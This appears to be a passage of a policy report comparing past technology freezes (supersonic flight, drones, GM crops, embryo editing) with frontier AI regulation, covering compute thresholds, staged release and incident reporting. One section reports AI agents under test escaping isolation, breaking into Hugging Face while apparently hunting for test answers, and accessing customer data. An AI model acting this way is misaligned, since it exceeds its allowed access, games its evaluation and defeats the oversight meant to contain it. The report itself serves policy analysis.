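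| | 1950–1975 | 1976–1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals that became final rules | 89% | 88% |
| Final within 200 days of the proposal | about 80% | about 40% |
| Final within a year | about 90% | about 65% |

The department's average yearly output of rules also rose by more than 50 per cent. Rules took longer to complete, but agencies didn't issue fewer of them or abandon more. The rise in output is weaker evidence than it looks, because new laws such as the Endangered Species Act required many of the additional rules.

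Other studies had similar results. The Regulatory Review's *In Search of Slowness* (2012) describes an earlier study by the same pair that covered every federal agency over nearly two decades and cast doubt on ossification. A review on Jotwell, a site where law professors recommend articles, cites a 1992 study of 150 EPA rules that found almost no link between White House review and delay. Yackee and Yackee (2025), in *Procedural constraints and regulatory ossification in the US states*, surveyed 1,460 heads of state agencies and found that those agencies still issue many rules.

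Agencies also revise their rules far more often than the thesis implies. In *Dynamic Rulemaking*, Wagner, West and colleagues counted 462 revisions to 183 original rules at three federal agencies, or about two and a half per rule. Agencies made many of these changes because regulated companies asked for them, and they often did so without inviting public comment.

McGarity has replied to his critics by narrowing the claim to "high stakes" rules, those that industries will spend heavily to fight. The drone rule seems to fit. It missed its deadline 16 months after it was proposed, and by then it had already taken longer than about two thirds of the Interior Department's later rules. But the narrower claim is hard to test, because a long fight is part of what makes a rule look important.

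The Interior data have a more serious limitation for the cases compared here, because the study measures time only from when an agency publishes a proposal. The DEA took more than 16 years to propose its special registration and less than two to finish it. The FAA took 53 years to propose lifting the supersonic ban. The study would miss nearly all of that delay, and it acknowledges that it can't count the proposals that agencies never dared to make.

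Even so, ossification explains little of the difference within the pairs. The FAA used the same procedure for drones within sight as it would have needed for supersonic aircraft. Europe's GM law and the embryo rider are legislation, so the ossification of American rulemaking can't explain them. The finding that companies prompt many revisions fits the record better. Thousands of businesses were asking the FAA to revise its drone rules when it did so, but almost no one with an aircraft to sell was asking it to lift the supersonic ban.

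### Planned adaptation

Some regulators deliberately revise their rules as knowledge improves. In *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010) looked for American programmes in which the government had committed in advance to reviewing a policy and was gathering new evidence for that review.

The researchers found 32 federal initiatives that sounded promising. They dropped more than half because they could not confirm that the initiatives had happened, or because the initiatives had changed nothing of substance. One of these was an FAA plan to ask the public for the "worst three" FAA rules. Some other programmes either studied the effects of rules or changed the rules, but did not do both. The remaining five covered air pollution limits, aircraft safety, the monitoring of drugs after they go on sale, and nutrition standards for people and for animals.

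The limits on airborne particles are the fullest example. A 1977 amendment requires the EPA to review its air standards every five years. The agency first limited the total weight of particles. After research linked smaller particles more strongly to disease, it changed its target to those under 10 micrometres across and later added a limit for those under 2.5. Congress also paid for a ten-year research programme timed to inform the coming reviews. The EPA has often missed the five-year deadline, but it has changed the standard several times. Estimates cited by McCray and colleagues imply that cutting particle pollution accounts for about two thirds of the measured benefits of all federal regulation.

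In all five programmes, one body assesses the evidence and another decides what to do about it. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates air crashes, for example, but the FAA writes the rules. Congress made the board independent in 1975, after cargo doors failed in flight on some DC-10 airliners and critics accused the FAA of resisting the board's advice.

Planned adaptation has little support inside government. Outsiders, usually Congress, imposed the strongest arrangements on the agencies. Some officials told the researchers that they lacked the resources to reopen old rules. The study suggests that officials may also fear looking inconsistent, and that companies may prefer a poor but stable rule to a better one that keeps changing. The search was informal, so five out of 32 is not a reliable estimate of how rare planned adaptation is. Interest in it has continued, and IRGC's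 conference report *Planning Adaptive Risk Regulation* (2018) covers its possible use for driverless cars, synthetic biology and precision medicine.

The FAA appears on this short list for aircraft safety, but it also kept the supersonic ban for half a century, so an agency can evidently adapt its rules in one programme and not in another. Among the five technologies, drones flown within the operator's sight come closest to planned adaptation, since the FAA collected data from waivers and then widened the general permission. Medicare's telemedicine cover has a review date but no actual review.

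### Early uncertainty and later lock-in

*A theory of international technology regulation*, by the political scientist Florian Rabitz, offers a different explanation for why rules fail to change. Rabitz attributes weak early agreements partly to uncertainty, but also to conflicting interests. The few countries with most of the ability to use a new technology want freedom to exploit it, while the rest want protection or a share of the benefits. That ability spreads over time, but by then industries and institutions have developed around the early rules, making them hard to change.

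Rabitz's main example is nuclear safety. Within a year of the 1986 Chernobyl accident, governments agreed on treaties about notifying and helping one another, and in 1994 they agreed on a general safety convention. These mostly made existing voluntary standards binding. Rabitz thinks governments would have agreed on stronger oversight if they had not been locked in to the existing rules. This is plausible but hard to prove, because many governments dislike foreign inspectors regardless of the rules' history.

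The theory fits the international parts of the five cases fairly well. For instance, ICAO still has no standard for sonic booms in cruising flight. The theory fits the domestic freezes less well, because those began with a strict rule instead of a weak one. A strict early rule can keep an industry from growing large enough to fight it. In telemedicine, lock-in favoured permission once patients and clinics had reorganised around video appointments.

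### How the rules on recombinant DNA loosened

A technology that starts under strict limits can still advance. In 1974, biologists halted some experiments with recombinant DNA (DNA joined from different organisms) because they feared that an altered bacterium might escape and spread disease. After the Asilomar conference of February 1975, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of America's biomedical research, turned the scientists' recommendations into guidelines and issued them in June 1976.

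The guidelines assigned each kind of experiment to one of four levels of containment, from ordinary laboratory practice to a sealed building. Some experiments also required bacteria weakened so that they would die outside the laboratory. A few experiments remained forbidden, including the cloning of genes for the most potent toxins. The guidelines called for a review at least once a year.

Specialists who met in 1977 concluded that the standard laboratory strain of the bacterium *E. coli* was very unlikely to become a germ that could cause an epidemic. NIH scientists then tested something close to a worst case by putting the DNA of a mouse virus into bacteria and exposing mice to them. Two years after the meeting, they reported that the bacteria were far less infectious than the virus. Critics disputed how far this result applied to other organisms. NIH relaxed the guidelines in 1979 and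 again in 1980, and by the early 1980s most laboratory experiments no longer needed its approval in advance. In 1982 the FDA approved human insulin made by engineered bacteria.

Several features of the rules helped. Most experiments could go ahead under conditions, so researchers gained experience while the restrictions were in force. NIH could amend its guidelines without a vote in Congress, where bills to put controls into law had failed in the late 1970s. The guidelines also had thousands of users who wanted them relaxed and could produce the relevant evidence. Relying on those users was also a weakness, because scientists were largely judging the risks of their own work. No epidemic has followed in five decades, which suggests that they judged those risks correctly.

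The technology also helped, because a laboratory can sterilise a failed culture, whereas a failed attempt at heritable editing could produce a sick child. But the rules loosened only for laboratory work. Companies that wanted to plant crops made with the same technique in European fields were subject to the GMO law.

### Ranking the predictors

The final table combines the five features of rules with the nine features of technology and industry from the earlier comparison. A pair supports a feature as a predictor if the feature was clearly stronger on the more open side, and counts against it if the feature was stronger on the restricted side. Pairs in which the two sides were very similar don't count.

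Holding the technology constant also holds most of its features constant, so this method can rarely show whether those features affected the outcome. A low ranking for reversibility or measurable harm is therefore not evidence that these don't matter. Incumbents rank higher as an explanation here than they did before, because the pairs show doctors and pilots taking different positions on similar uses of one technology.

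The presence of existing users fits the most pairs, but only because of the three narrower pairs. On the first five alone, five predictors would tie with two pairs each. The idea for this predictor also came from the import and licence pairs, so they can't serve as an independent test of it. The count doesn't establish causes either. For example, MON810 had growers and 1507 had none, but the Commission's silence probably did more than the growers to keep MON810 lawful.

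| Predictor | Feature of | Pairs in support | Pairs against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing users | Industry | 5 (GM crops, drones, GM imports, Bt maize, licences) | 0 |
| Bystanders spared | Technology | 3 (drones, supersonic flight, GM imports) | 0 |
| Quiet incumbents | Industry | 3 (drones, telemedicine, licences) | 0 |
| Exemptions for the main use | Rules | 2 (telemedicine, embryos) | 0 |
| Rule aimed at the harm | Rules | 2 (GM crops, supersonic flight) | 0 |
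| Broad benefit | Industry | 2 (telemedicine, licences) | 1 (drones) |
| Default favours permission | Rules | 1 (Bt maize) | 0 |
| Easy to stop | Technology | 1 (GM imports) | 0 |
| Small trials | Technology | 1 (drones) | 0 |
| Cheap trials | Technology | 1 (drones) | 0 |
| Sunset clause | Rules | 1 (telemedicine) | 1 (GM crops) |
| Measurable harm | Technology | 0 | 0 |
| Exit | Industry | 0 | 0 |
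| Deadlines for the regulator | Rules | 0 | 0 |

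## Does frontier AI resemble the technologies that stalled?

Existing users are the best-supported predictor in that ranking, and more than a billion people were using AI before governments had written most of their rules for it. None of the five technologies had nearly as many users under its restrictive rule. If users were all that mattered, a freeze would be very unlikely. The other predictors are less one-sided, and some imply different outcomes for the models people already use and the more capable ones companies are still developing.

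| Predictor | Frontier AI in December 2026 | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Existing users | More than a billion people | Away from a freeze |
| Broad benefit | Many users notice a gain for themselves | Away from a freeze |
| Default outcome | American companies can generally release a model without asking permission first | Away from a freeze |
| Quiet incumbents | The leading firms are rich and want to build, though one of their heads has asked for a slower pace | Mostly away |
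| Small trials | Easy for ordinary uses, hard for the most dangerous abilities | Unclear |
| Easy to stop | A company can switch off a service but can't recall copied software | Unclear |
| Cheap trials | Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips | Towards a freeze |
| Bystanders spared | Neighbours of data centres bear costs, as do companies whose systems AI agents have entered | Towards a freeze |

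The table leaves out exemptions for the main use and limits aimed at the harm, because they matter only once a restrictive rule exists.

### Who would resist a freeze?

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) expects restraint to become politically harder as people, businesses and armed forces come to depend on AI. He adds that investors who funded data centres expecting models to keep improving would lose money if progress stopped. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to keep the option of stopping AI development.

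But users mostly defend what they already have. Europe kept importing GM feed because it relied on it, without widely adopting GM seed on its own farms. A halt on training more capable models would only deprive users of improvements they haven't seen yet. Barnett's plan would let people keep using existing models, as would *Stop!* (Ralston, 2026), a technology investor's plea to the AI companies. A billion users are therefore strong evidence that today's chatbots won't be banned, but much weaker evidence that the training of their successors won't be halted.

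The companies are a bigger obstacle to a halt because, unlike the would-be makers of supersonic airliners, they have products, money and lobbyists. But they don't all want the same thing. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on AI companies, including his own, to slow down, and EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* asked whether this was a safety measure or a strategic retreat. Unlike the gene-therapy executives who opposed embryo editing in 2015, Amodei asked for limits on his own business. A leading company might still gain from a rule that stopped others from catching up.

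Competition across borders also suggests that AI won't freeze, but in the five cases the option of moving elsewhere predicted little about which technologies stalled. Competition may have more influence on AI because states are competing too, whereas no government thought its security depended on GM maize or video consultations. Barnett argues that a government that slows its own AI companies risks falling behind rivals in military as well as economic power.

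### The votes on data centres

On 3 November 2026, Americans voted on 41 local measures in 10 states to restrict the building of data centres, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry lost 40 of the votes (Stanciuc, 2026, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*) and won only in Harwood, North Dakota. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) reports that 77 per cent of voters opposed development and that more than half of the measures began as citizens' initiatives.

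Data centres closely resemble sonic booms in who bears the harm. People nearby may face higher electricity bills, water shortages and air pollution, while most users live elsewhere. The opposition looks even stronger than in Oklahoma City, where about 27 per cent of residents could not accept the booms by the end of the tests. But town votes on data centres aren't really comparable with that figure, because a town usually holds one only after somebody has organised against a project, whereas Borsky's interviewers questioned a cross-section of residents.

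A company that loses a local vote on a data centre can build somewhere else, an option that an airline flying from New York to Los Angeles did not have. The votes would slow AI only if refusals spread to whole states or made sites scarce. There are some signs of that. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) notes that Gina Hinojosa, who won the race for governor of Texas, had called for a moratorium on data centres until the legislature could pass restrictions.

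Krueger (2026) argues in *The midterms weren't really about data centers* that voters want a pause on AI itself, and that governments should enforce one by targeting chips. But the complaints Mahoney heard about were mostly local. A company that generated its own clean power and paid for its own water might satisfy many of these voters without training any fewer models.

### Incidents and lawsuits

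In 2026, AI agents under test got into the systems of outside organisations several times. In the best-known case, in July, experimental OpenAI models undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation got past the controls meant to isolate them from the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the agents were apparently looking for the answers to their test and that they accessed five customer datasets. OpenAI said it was tightening its isolation and monitoring.

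California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the company had told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had disclosed only 27 to the public. Eight other states had already sued on 14 October. Their complaints mostly concern harm to ChatGPT's users, especially children, but also mention the agents, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). Bernard and Hendrix point out in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) that the states filed separately but coordinated their suits and used the same lawyers.

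Lawsuits like these are more likely to put conditions on a technology than to freeze it. They come after the harm, and they don't require a company to get approval before it sells anything. In August 2026 Meta settled similar claims about teenagers and social media for $18 billion and agreed to add safety measures, but it did not have to close Facebook or Instagram.

The financial threat to OpenAI is hard to judge. California wants $2,500 from each of two defendants for every proven violation of its competition law. The maximum would be about $400,000 if a court counted only the 80 or so incidents, but $5 billion if it counted a million misled customers. The state also wants court orders to end what it calls a public nuisance, and the orders could restrict testing more than any fine.

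The incidents may affect officials more than the lawsuits do, because visible victims give an official a reason to refuse. Before 2026, most warnings about AI agents were hypothetical.

### Where the comparison breaks down

With all five technologies, the main harm came from use. A supersonic aircraft causes a boom only when it flies, and an edited embryo can pass on its changes only if it leaves the laboratory. Regulators could therefore wait for the first flight, planting or pregnancy. AI may be dangerous before it is sold, as the July incident showed on a small scale. Barnett worries most about models that can do AI research, because a company could use one internally to build a more dangerous successor before selling either. The closest precedent is the 1974 pause on recombinant DNA, which halted experiments rather than sales.

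An AI company can't be sure of destroying a model the way biologists can sterilise a failed culture. Barnett estimates that training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised processors, while a few are enough to run it afterwards. The best openly published models have *weights*, the numbers that encode what a model has learned, of about one terabyte, which a one-gigabit-per-second connection could copy in a little over two hours. Ordinary training also leaves many copies on different machines, and nobody has found a way to prove to a rival country that all of them are gone. Smuggled soya seed was hard to recall in Brazil even though farmers needed whole growing seasons to multiply it.

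The risk from AI may also not grow in proportion to its use. If drone flights double, accidents should roughly double, so a regulator can allow a few flights, count the accidents and then allow more. But a single AI system might do enormous harm, in which case a billion harmless conversations would be poor evidence of safety. The number of models matters more. Suppose companies had released 20 leading models without a catastrophe. By the same rough rule that applied to drone deliveries, that record couldn't rule out a risk as high as 15 per cent per model (3 ÷ 20), though the true risk could be far lower. The next model would also be more capable than any of the 20, so their record might not apply to it.

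The last difference is how fast AI changes. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If a model takes 10,000 chips to train today, one chip would be enough to train an equally capable model in about eight years at the slower rate, or a little over two at the faster. Neither rate is certain to last that long. But the FAA took nine years to get from its 2007 policy to a general rule for small drones, and an AI rule that took as long might control equipment that developers no longer needed.

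Barnett concludes that governments should prepare early, because they may not recognise the point of no return until they have passed it. This is Collingridge's dilemma with higher stakes. Collingridge judged decisions by how easy they are to correct. By that test, a halt looks better than a leaked model because a government can end a halt, although it may not do so, as with the embryo rider.

### Earlier comparisons

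*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a report for the research organisation RAND, compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. The first four columns of answers below come from that report. The last column gives answers to the same questions for AI in late 2026.

| Question | Nuclear technology | Internet | Encryption | Genetic engineering | Frontier AI |
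|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious security or safety risks? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Both civilian and military uses? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Hard for newcomers to develop? | Yes | Less so over time | No | No | Yes to train, no to run a copy |
| Physical parts that governments can control? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Chips, but not copied models |

Vermeer thought that controls like those on nuclear materials could suit AI if AI stayed expensive, dangerous and dependent on hardware that inspectors can watch. Training a leading model fits that description fairly well. Once somebody has copied a model, encryption is a better comparison. The US government tried to restrict the export of encryption software but failed to stop it from spreading.

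Vermeer also doubted that a moratorium on AI could work without agreement about the risks. The 1974 pause on recombinant DNA succeeded because a small community of researchers agreed on a narrow set of technical dangers. Embryo editing involved more people and deeper ethical disputes, and scientists split over whether to call for a moratorium. In March 2023 an open letter asked AI laboratories to pause for six months, but even many of its signatories ignored it. Vermeer acknowledged that an incident that made the public "starkly aware of catastrophic risks" might change this.

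The events of July 2026 tested that prediction only weakly, because they did little damage. Support for a halt has grown but is still far from consensus. *DealBook AGI panel* (Constantin, 2026) describes a conference panel where the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks called for a pause on frontier training. Max Hodak, who runs a brain-implant company, replied that a ban on training would mean "an exhaustive surveillance state".

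Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar, has collected dozens of cases in which governments or companies abandoned a technology that many people had thought inevitable. By his count, states started or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and gave up most of them. He thinks people underestimate how common restraint is, because a weapon that nobody built leaves few records. But he found that restraint came more easily when a technology had no profitable use during its development, when one institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. AI already has profitable uses and many competing developers. Public dislike has grown, at least towards data centres, so that condition looks stronger than it did when he wrote in 2022.

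In *Lessons from the Past for Regulating AI* (2024), the regulation scholar Susan Dudley compares AI with commercial flight, biotechnology and the internet. She asks whether AI's risks are so new that they need an entirely new framework, or whether existing principles and authorities can deal with some of them. The United States relied on existing authorities for GM crops in 1986, and the state lawsuits do something similar by applying old consumer and nuisance laws to a new product. Existing law is less suited to catastrophic risks, because a court can't compensate anyone for a catastrophe the way it can compensate a hacked company.

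Each comparison depends heavily on which technologies its author picked. Nuclear weapons make international inspection look natural, while the internet makes it look excessive.

### Would a pause store up a jump?

One objection to a temporary halt is that chips would keep improving while it lasted. When it ended, companies could immediately train far larger models, and abilities might jump suddenly, leaving people less time to adjust. Researchers call this stored-up progress an *overhang*.

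In AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, Jeffrey Heninger searched several hundred graphs of technological progress for a steady trend, a pause with an outside cause, and then a rapid return to the trend. He found no good example. The closest was the land speed record, which barely moved between 1939 and 1963 while engineers developed jet engines for aircraft. Drivers then put jet engines in cars and broke the record repeatedly for two years, but never quite got back to the old trend.

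Heninger suggests several reasons. Temporary bans tend to become permanent or leave stricter rules behind. Investors and talented people move to other fields. And a ban reduces demand for the technology's inputs, so they improve more slowly too.

Telemedicine looks more like an overhang than anything on Heninger's list. Phones and internet connections improved for two decades while Medicare's rules stayed the same, and telehealth use then jumped in 2020. The jump was in use rather than technical performance, and the epidemic caused part of it. Still, it suggests that an overhang is more likely when an input has other customers, as phones did. AI companies are among the main buyers of advanced chips, so a complete halt would hurt chip makers badly. A halt that let people keep using today's models would hurt them much less, so Heninger's argument is weaker for that kind of halt.

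Growing computing power could also make a pause harder to sustain before it ended. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause between two rival countries, one six months behind the other, and assumes that computing power doubles every six months. A follower that cheated at the start would need 12 months to catch the halted leader, but after two years of pause it would need only 5.74 months, leaving the leader less time to notice and respond. Both countries then have to spend more on monitoring, and in Gan's example the agreement stops being worth its cost after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that to 31.8 months, while doubling it rules out an agreement from the start.

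Gan presents these numbers as an illustration rather than a forecast. They depend on computing power growing as fast during the pause as before it, which Heninger doubts. If chip production slowed sharply, a cheating country would gain much less from waiting.

### Nuclear power as a warning and as a precedent

In 1973 the US Atomic Energy Commission projected that nuclear power would supply 55.8 per cent of the country's electricity by 2000. It has supplied about 20 per cent since the late 1980s. Heninger gives these figures in AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* and blames safety rules that kept tightening until new plants were uneconomic.

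People who fear over-regulation see the reactors that were never built as a loss that nobody voted for, which includes deaths from coal smoke. Freezing AI development might likewise leave diseases untreated that AI could have helped cure. An essay from AEI, a Washington think tank that favours free markets, likens early AI rules to the "red flag" laws for early motor vehicles, such as the British law that required someone to walk ahead of the vehicle. Bronwyn Howell argues in AEI's *Regulating AI* that constraints imposed too early also stop good developments, and Brookings' *History's message about regulating AI* recommends regulating a technology's effects instead of reacting to broad fears about it. The five cases support part of this argument. The supersonic ban and the embryo rider both show that a rule can stay in force long after anyone last seriously reviewed the reasons for it. The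 argument is weaker where the feared effect is a catastrophe, because a regulator who waits for the effect to appear will act too late to prevent it.

Some writers fear that stopping AI would be worse than a lost opportunity. Heninger quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who put the chance of ruin or severe decline within a century at more than 50 per cent if the world never gets advanced AI, compared with about 20 per cent for AI destroying the world. (Alexander still thought short, careful pauses could help.) Heninger replies that nothing terrible happened when nuclear power stalled. Other industries kept growing, and life in the United States went on improving.

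Supporters of a halt read the same history as proof that one is possible. The Business and Human Rights Centre reports that more than 60 civil society organisations and experts have called for a global moratorium on frontier AI (*60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*). Some world leaders have moved in that direction. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) welcomed calls at the United Nations in September for pacing and coordination, but wanted practical measures to follow. Heninger doubts that a halt would need a police state, because few companies can make advanced chips, the most innovative research tends to cluster in a few cities, and a government can punish its own citizens for forbidden work they do abroad. He concedes that AI research is easier to do remotely than most research, and that his evidence covers pauses of about 50 years, not 1,000.

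Nuclear power is probably the best precedent for what supporters of a halt want. Existing American reactors kept running and supplying millions of customers, while companies started almost no new ones. The history of nuclear power also shows that large, well-connected firms and satisfied users don't guarantee that an industry can keep expanding.

The stalled technologies fall short as a model for a worldwide halt because none of the freezes was complete. American farmers grew the crops that Europe refused, France kept building reactors, and foreign clinics offered a fertility treatment that the United States had blocked. These exceptions did not defeat the purpose of the national rules. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which proposes a halt that might last decades, argues that one developer anywhere could endanger everyone.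 By that standard, even the near-universal rejection of heritable genome editing failed, because He Jiankui defied it and three children were born from embryos he had edited.

Many researchers think all of these analogies are too weak to guide policy. Vermeer concludes that AI is both like and unlike all four of the technologies he compares it with, and he repeats Maas's warning that "half the lessons from history are wrong, but we don't know which half". This objection is strongest against predictions that depend on what a technology can do, such as how far an accident would spread or how quickly a banned product would improve. It is weaker against findings about governments. The embryo rider, for example, is fair evidence of what Congress tends to do with a one-year ban, though not of whether an AI model is dangerous.

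## Which regulatory designs could carry over to frontier AI?

AI laws, bills and company policies already use several of the kinds of rule that have been applied to drones and embryo editing. The history of those technologies is some evidence of how officials behave under such rules, but poor evidence of how dangerous an AI model is.

### Compute thresholds

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations (single steps of arithmetic). The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a "systemic risk". Like the Mach 1 limit, these thresholds are proxies. Officials can estimate the computing used to train a model far more easily than they can estimate its danger. Vermeer found that effective controls on earlier technologies mostly focused on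 physical assets, which helps explain the appeal of counting the operations that chips perform.

The speed limit covered every flight that would cause a sonic boom, including some whose boom would never reach the ground. A compute threshold has the opposite problem: it can miss dangerous models, because a model trained with far fewer than 10^26 operations can still be dangerous. The threshold can also cover harmless models, but this is a lighter burden than the speed limit's because their developers face paperwork rather than a ban.

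The compute threshold misses more capable models as training becomes more efficient. If the computing needed to train an equally capable model falls by a factor of k each year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today will take 10^26 ÷ k^t after t years. Barnett cites estimates of k from 3 to 60.

| Years from now | Operations needed if k = 3 | Operations needed if k = 60 |
|---|---|---|
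| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^24 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^22 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^20 |

A developer could therefore train an equally capable model below the EU's lower threshold after a little over two years at the slower rate, or about seven months at the faster. This matters more for help with biological weapons than for abilities that society can adapt to, such as finding software flaws that engineers have since fixed. Help with a biological weapon is just as dangerous when it comes from a model trained with less compute.

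*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) proposes letting an agency define "frontier model", because an agency can update a definition faster than a legislature can. The paper uses California's SB 1047 to show how quickly a fixed number can become outdated. The bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model built on a base model whose final training run had apparently cost less than $6 million. That figure excludes earlier research, but the gap is still large.

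Existing AI laws are only partly adaptable. The European Commission can amend the EU threshold for systemic risk and designate models below it as posing that risk. A developer whose model exceeds the threshold can argue that the model poses no such risk, an option airlines never had under the supersonic ban. In California, an agency recommends changes, but only legislators can make them.

The main federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), also starts with a threshold of 10^26. It requires a new official in the Commerce Department to review the threshold at least every two years, taking account of gains in efficiency, but the official may only raise it. At the rates above, two years of efficiency gains would call for a threshold 9 to 3,600 times lower to keep covering equally capable models. Raising the threshold would serve the reasonable aim of sparing companies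 whose models no longer stand out, but lowering it would take an act of Congress.

A trigger based on what a model can do avoids this problem. OpenAI's internal policy sets such thresholds, and its *Path to Astra* describes Astra as the first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. At that level, a model with the right tools can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. A capability trigger is closer to a performance standard, but it works only after somebody has trained the model and tested it well. OpenAI decided on 7 August that Astra might be at the Critical level and confirmed it on 1 September, so it had to act on a suspicion for more than three weeks. Regulators could sensibly combine the two triggers, using compute to decide which models need testing and the test results to decide what their developers must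 do.

*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes a proposal for thresholds that all developers would share. OpenAI suggests judging progress partly by *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Training methods that need less compute would make a compute threshold less reliable, but would not affect perplexity in the same way. Perplexity is still a proxy, though, because further training on specific tasks can make a model much better at hacking without making it better at predicting ordinary text.

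### Permission in stages

The FAA allowed limited drone operations, studied the results and then allowed more. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, sets out a similar sequence. A model starts in research, then goes to OpenAI's own staff and then to the public, with a review before each move. During research, training runs have no live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order.

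Starting with limited use can help a company improve its tests. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described how staff given limited use of a model built for long tasks saw new kinds of failure that the existing tests had missed. OpenAI suspended access and used the failures to build new tests, much as the FAA used its waivers to decide what a general rule should allow.

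The main difference is that a drone company needed the FAA's permission, while OpenAI decides for itself. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees them. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's corporate restructuring, quotes the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, as testifying that the committee had twice formally requested a delay of models. That shows some independence, but the committee is still part of the company whose models it may delay.

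The government also learned from drone waivers because its own staff processed them. OpenAI's review findings stay inside the company unless it publishes them or a law requires it to report them. The FRONTIER Act would generally require large developers to send the government a quarterly summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of frontier models.

Staged permission also assumes that the earliest stage is safe. A drone photographing a roof could hurt only a few people, but OpenAI's agents were still being tested when they entered Hugging Face in July. OpenAI has since added safeguards to training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the extra computing for monitoring at roughly 20 per cent of the computing being monitored. A company that skipped the monitoring could use that computing for its products, so a legal requirement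 for all companies would be more effective than one company's promise.

### Who has to act to stop a model?

European seed companies needed approval from the authorities, and maize 1507 went 24 years without getting it. American AI companies can mostly release a model unless someone stops them, and proposals for federal law differ in how hard it would be to stop a release.

| Design | If nobody acts | Who can block a release |
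|---|---|---|
| Licence before release | The model stays unreleased | The licensing agency, simply by not deciding |
| Government test with a deadline | The company may release | Nobody, under the test requirement alone |
| FRONTIER Act | The company may release | The Commerce secretary, by order |
| Anthropic's draft bill | The company may release | A federal court, if Commerce persuades it |

The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, reviewed a proposal of the second kind. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, would have to evaluate each model before release. It could not block the release, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed the deadline. The institute argued that CAISI's capacity would therefore limit the requirement's effect. If CAISI could finish six evaluations in the time allowed and companies submitted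 ten models, four could reach the public without a completed test. The deadline would prevent a deadlock like Europe's, but the number of models tested before release would depend on CAISI's budget.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use without a prior hearing after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office explains that the company could then demand a quick hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order. LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed the bill as pending in a House committee in September.

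Anthropic's draft, which Politico published on 16 October, reverses that sequence. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent and involve more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. It would also have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Commerce would then have to petition a federal court, and no other agency could suspend the model. The FRONTIER Act uses similar figures for harm, so the two texts differ more over who must prove the risk, and when, than over what counts as a catastrophe.

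According to *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026), the judge would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or to independent evaluators, and would have to weigh the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft does not mention the harm of not blocking it. Drug officials who are blamed only for bad approvals tend to reject too many drugs. A judge told to consider only the harm of blocking a model might make the opposite mistake and block too few.

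Anthropic has a reason to want a judge involved. Winter and Bullock describe a dispute in which the Department of War appeared to be misusing emergency powers to punish the company for its position in a contract negotiation. An official who can stop a dangerous model without going to court could use the same power against a political opponent whose model is safe. But a stolen model can be copied in hours, and Commerce would have to assemble its own detailed case before a judge could act. The FRONTIER Act's short suspension, followed by a hearing, protects better against that danger and still lets the company challenge an abuse.

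Anthropic told lawmakers it would rewrite the part of its draft that overrides state laws, calling the wording "not precise enough". In the policy framework it published in June, Anthropic (2026) had said that any doubt about such wording should be resolved in favour of the states. The company suggested that later proposals would address some of the other criticisms.

### Reports, audits and resident assessors

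Incident reports are the closest AI equivalent to the data the FAA plans to collect from long-distance drones. New York will require developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, and California allows 15 days. The FRONTIER Act would set a deadline of 72 hours, or 24 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. All of these deadlines are too long for a report to help stop a copied model from spreading, so the reports are mainly useful for learning from incidents.

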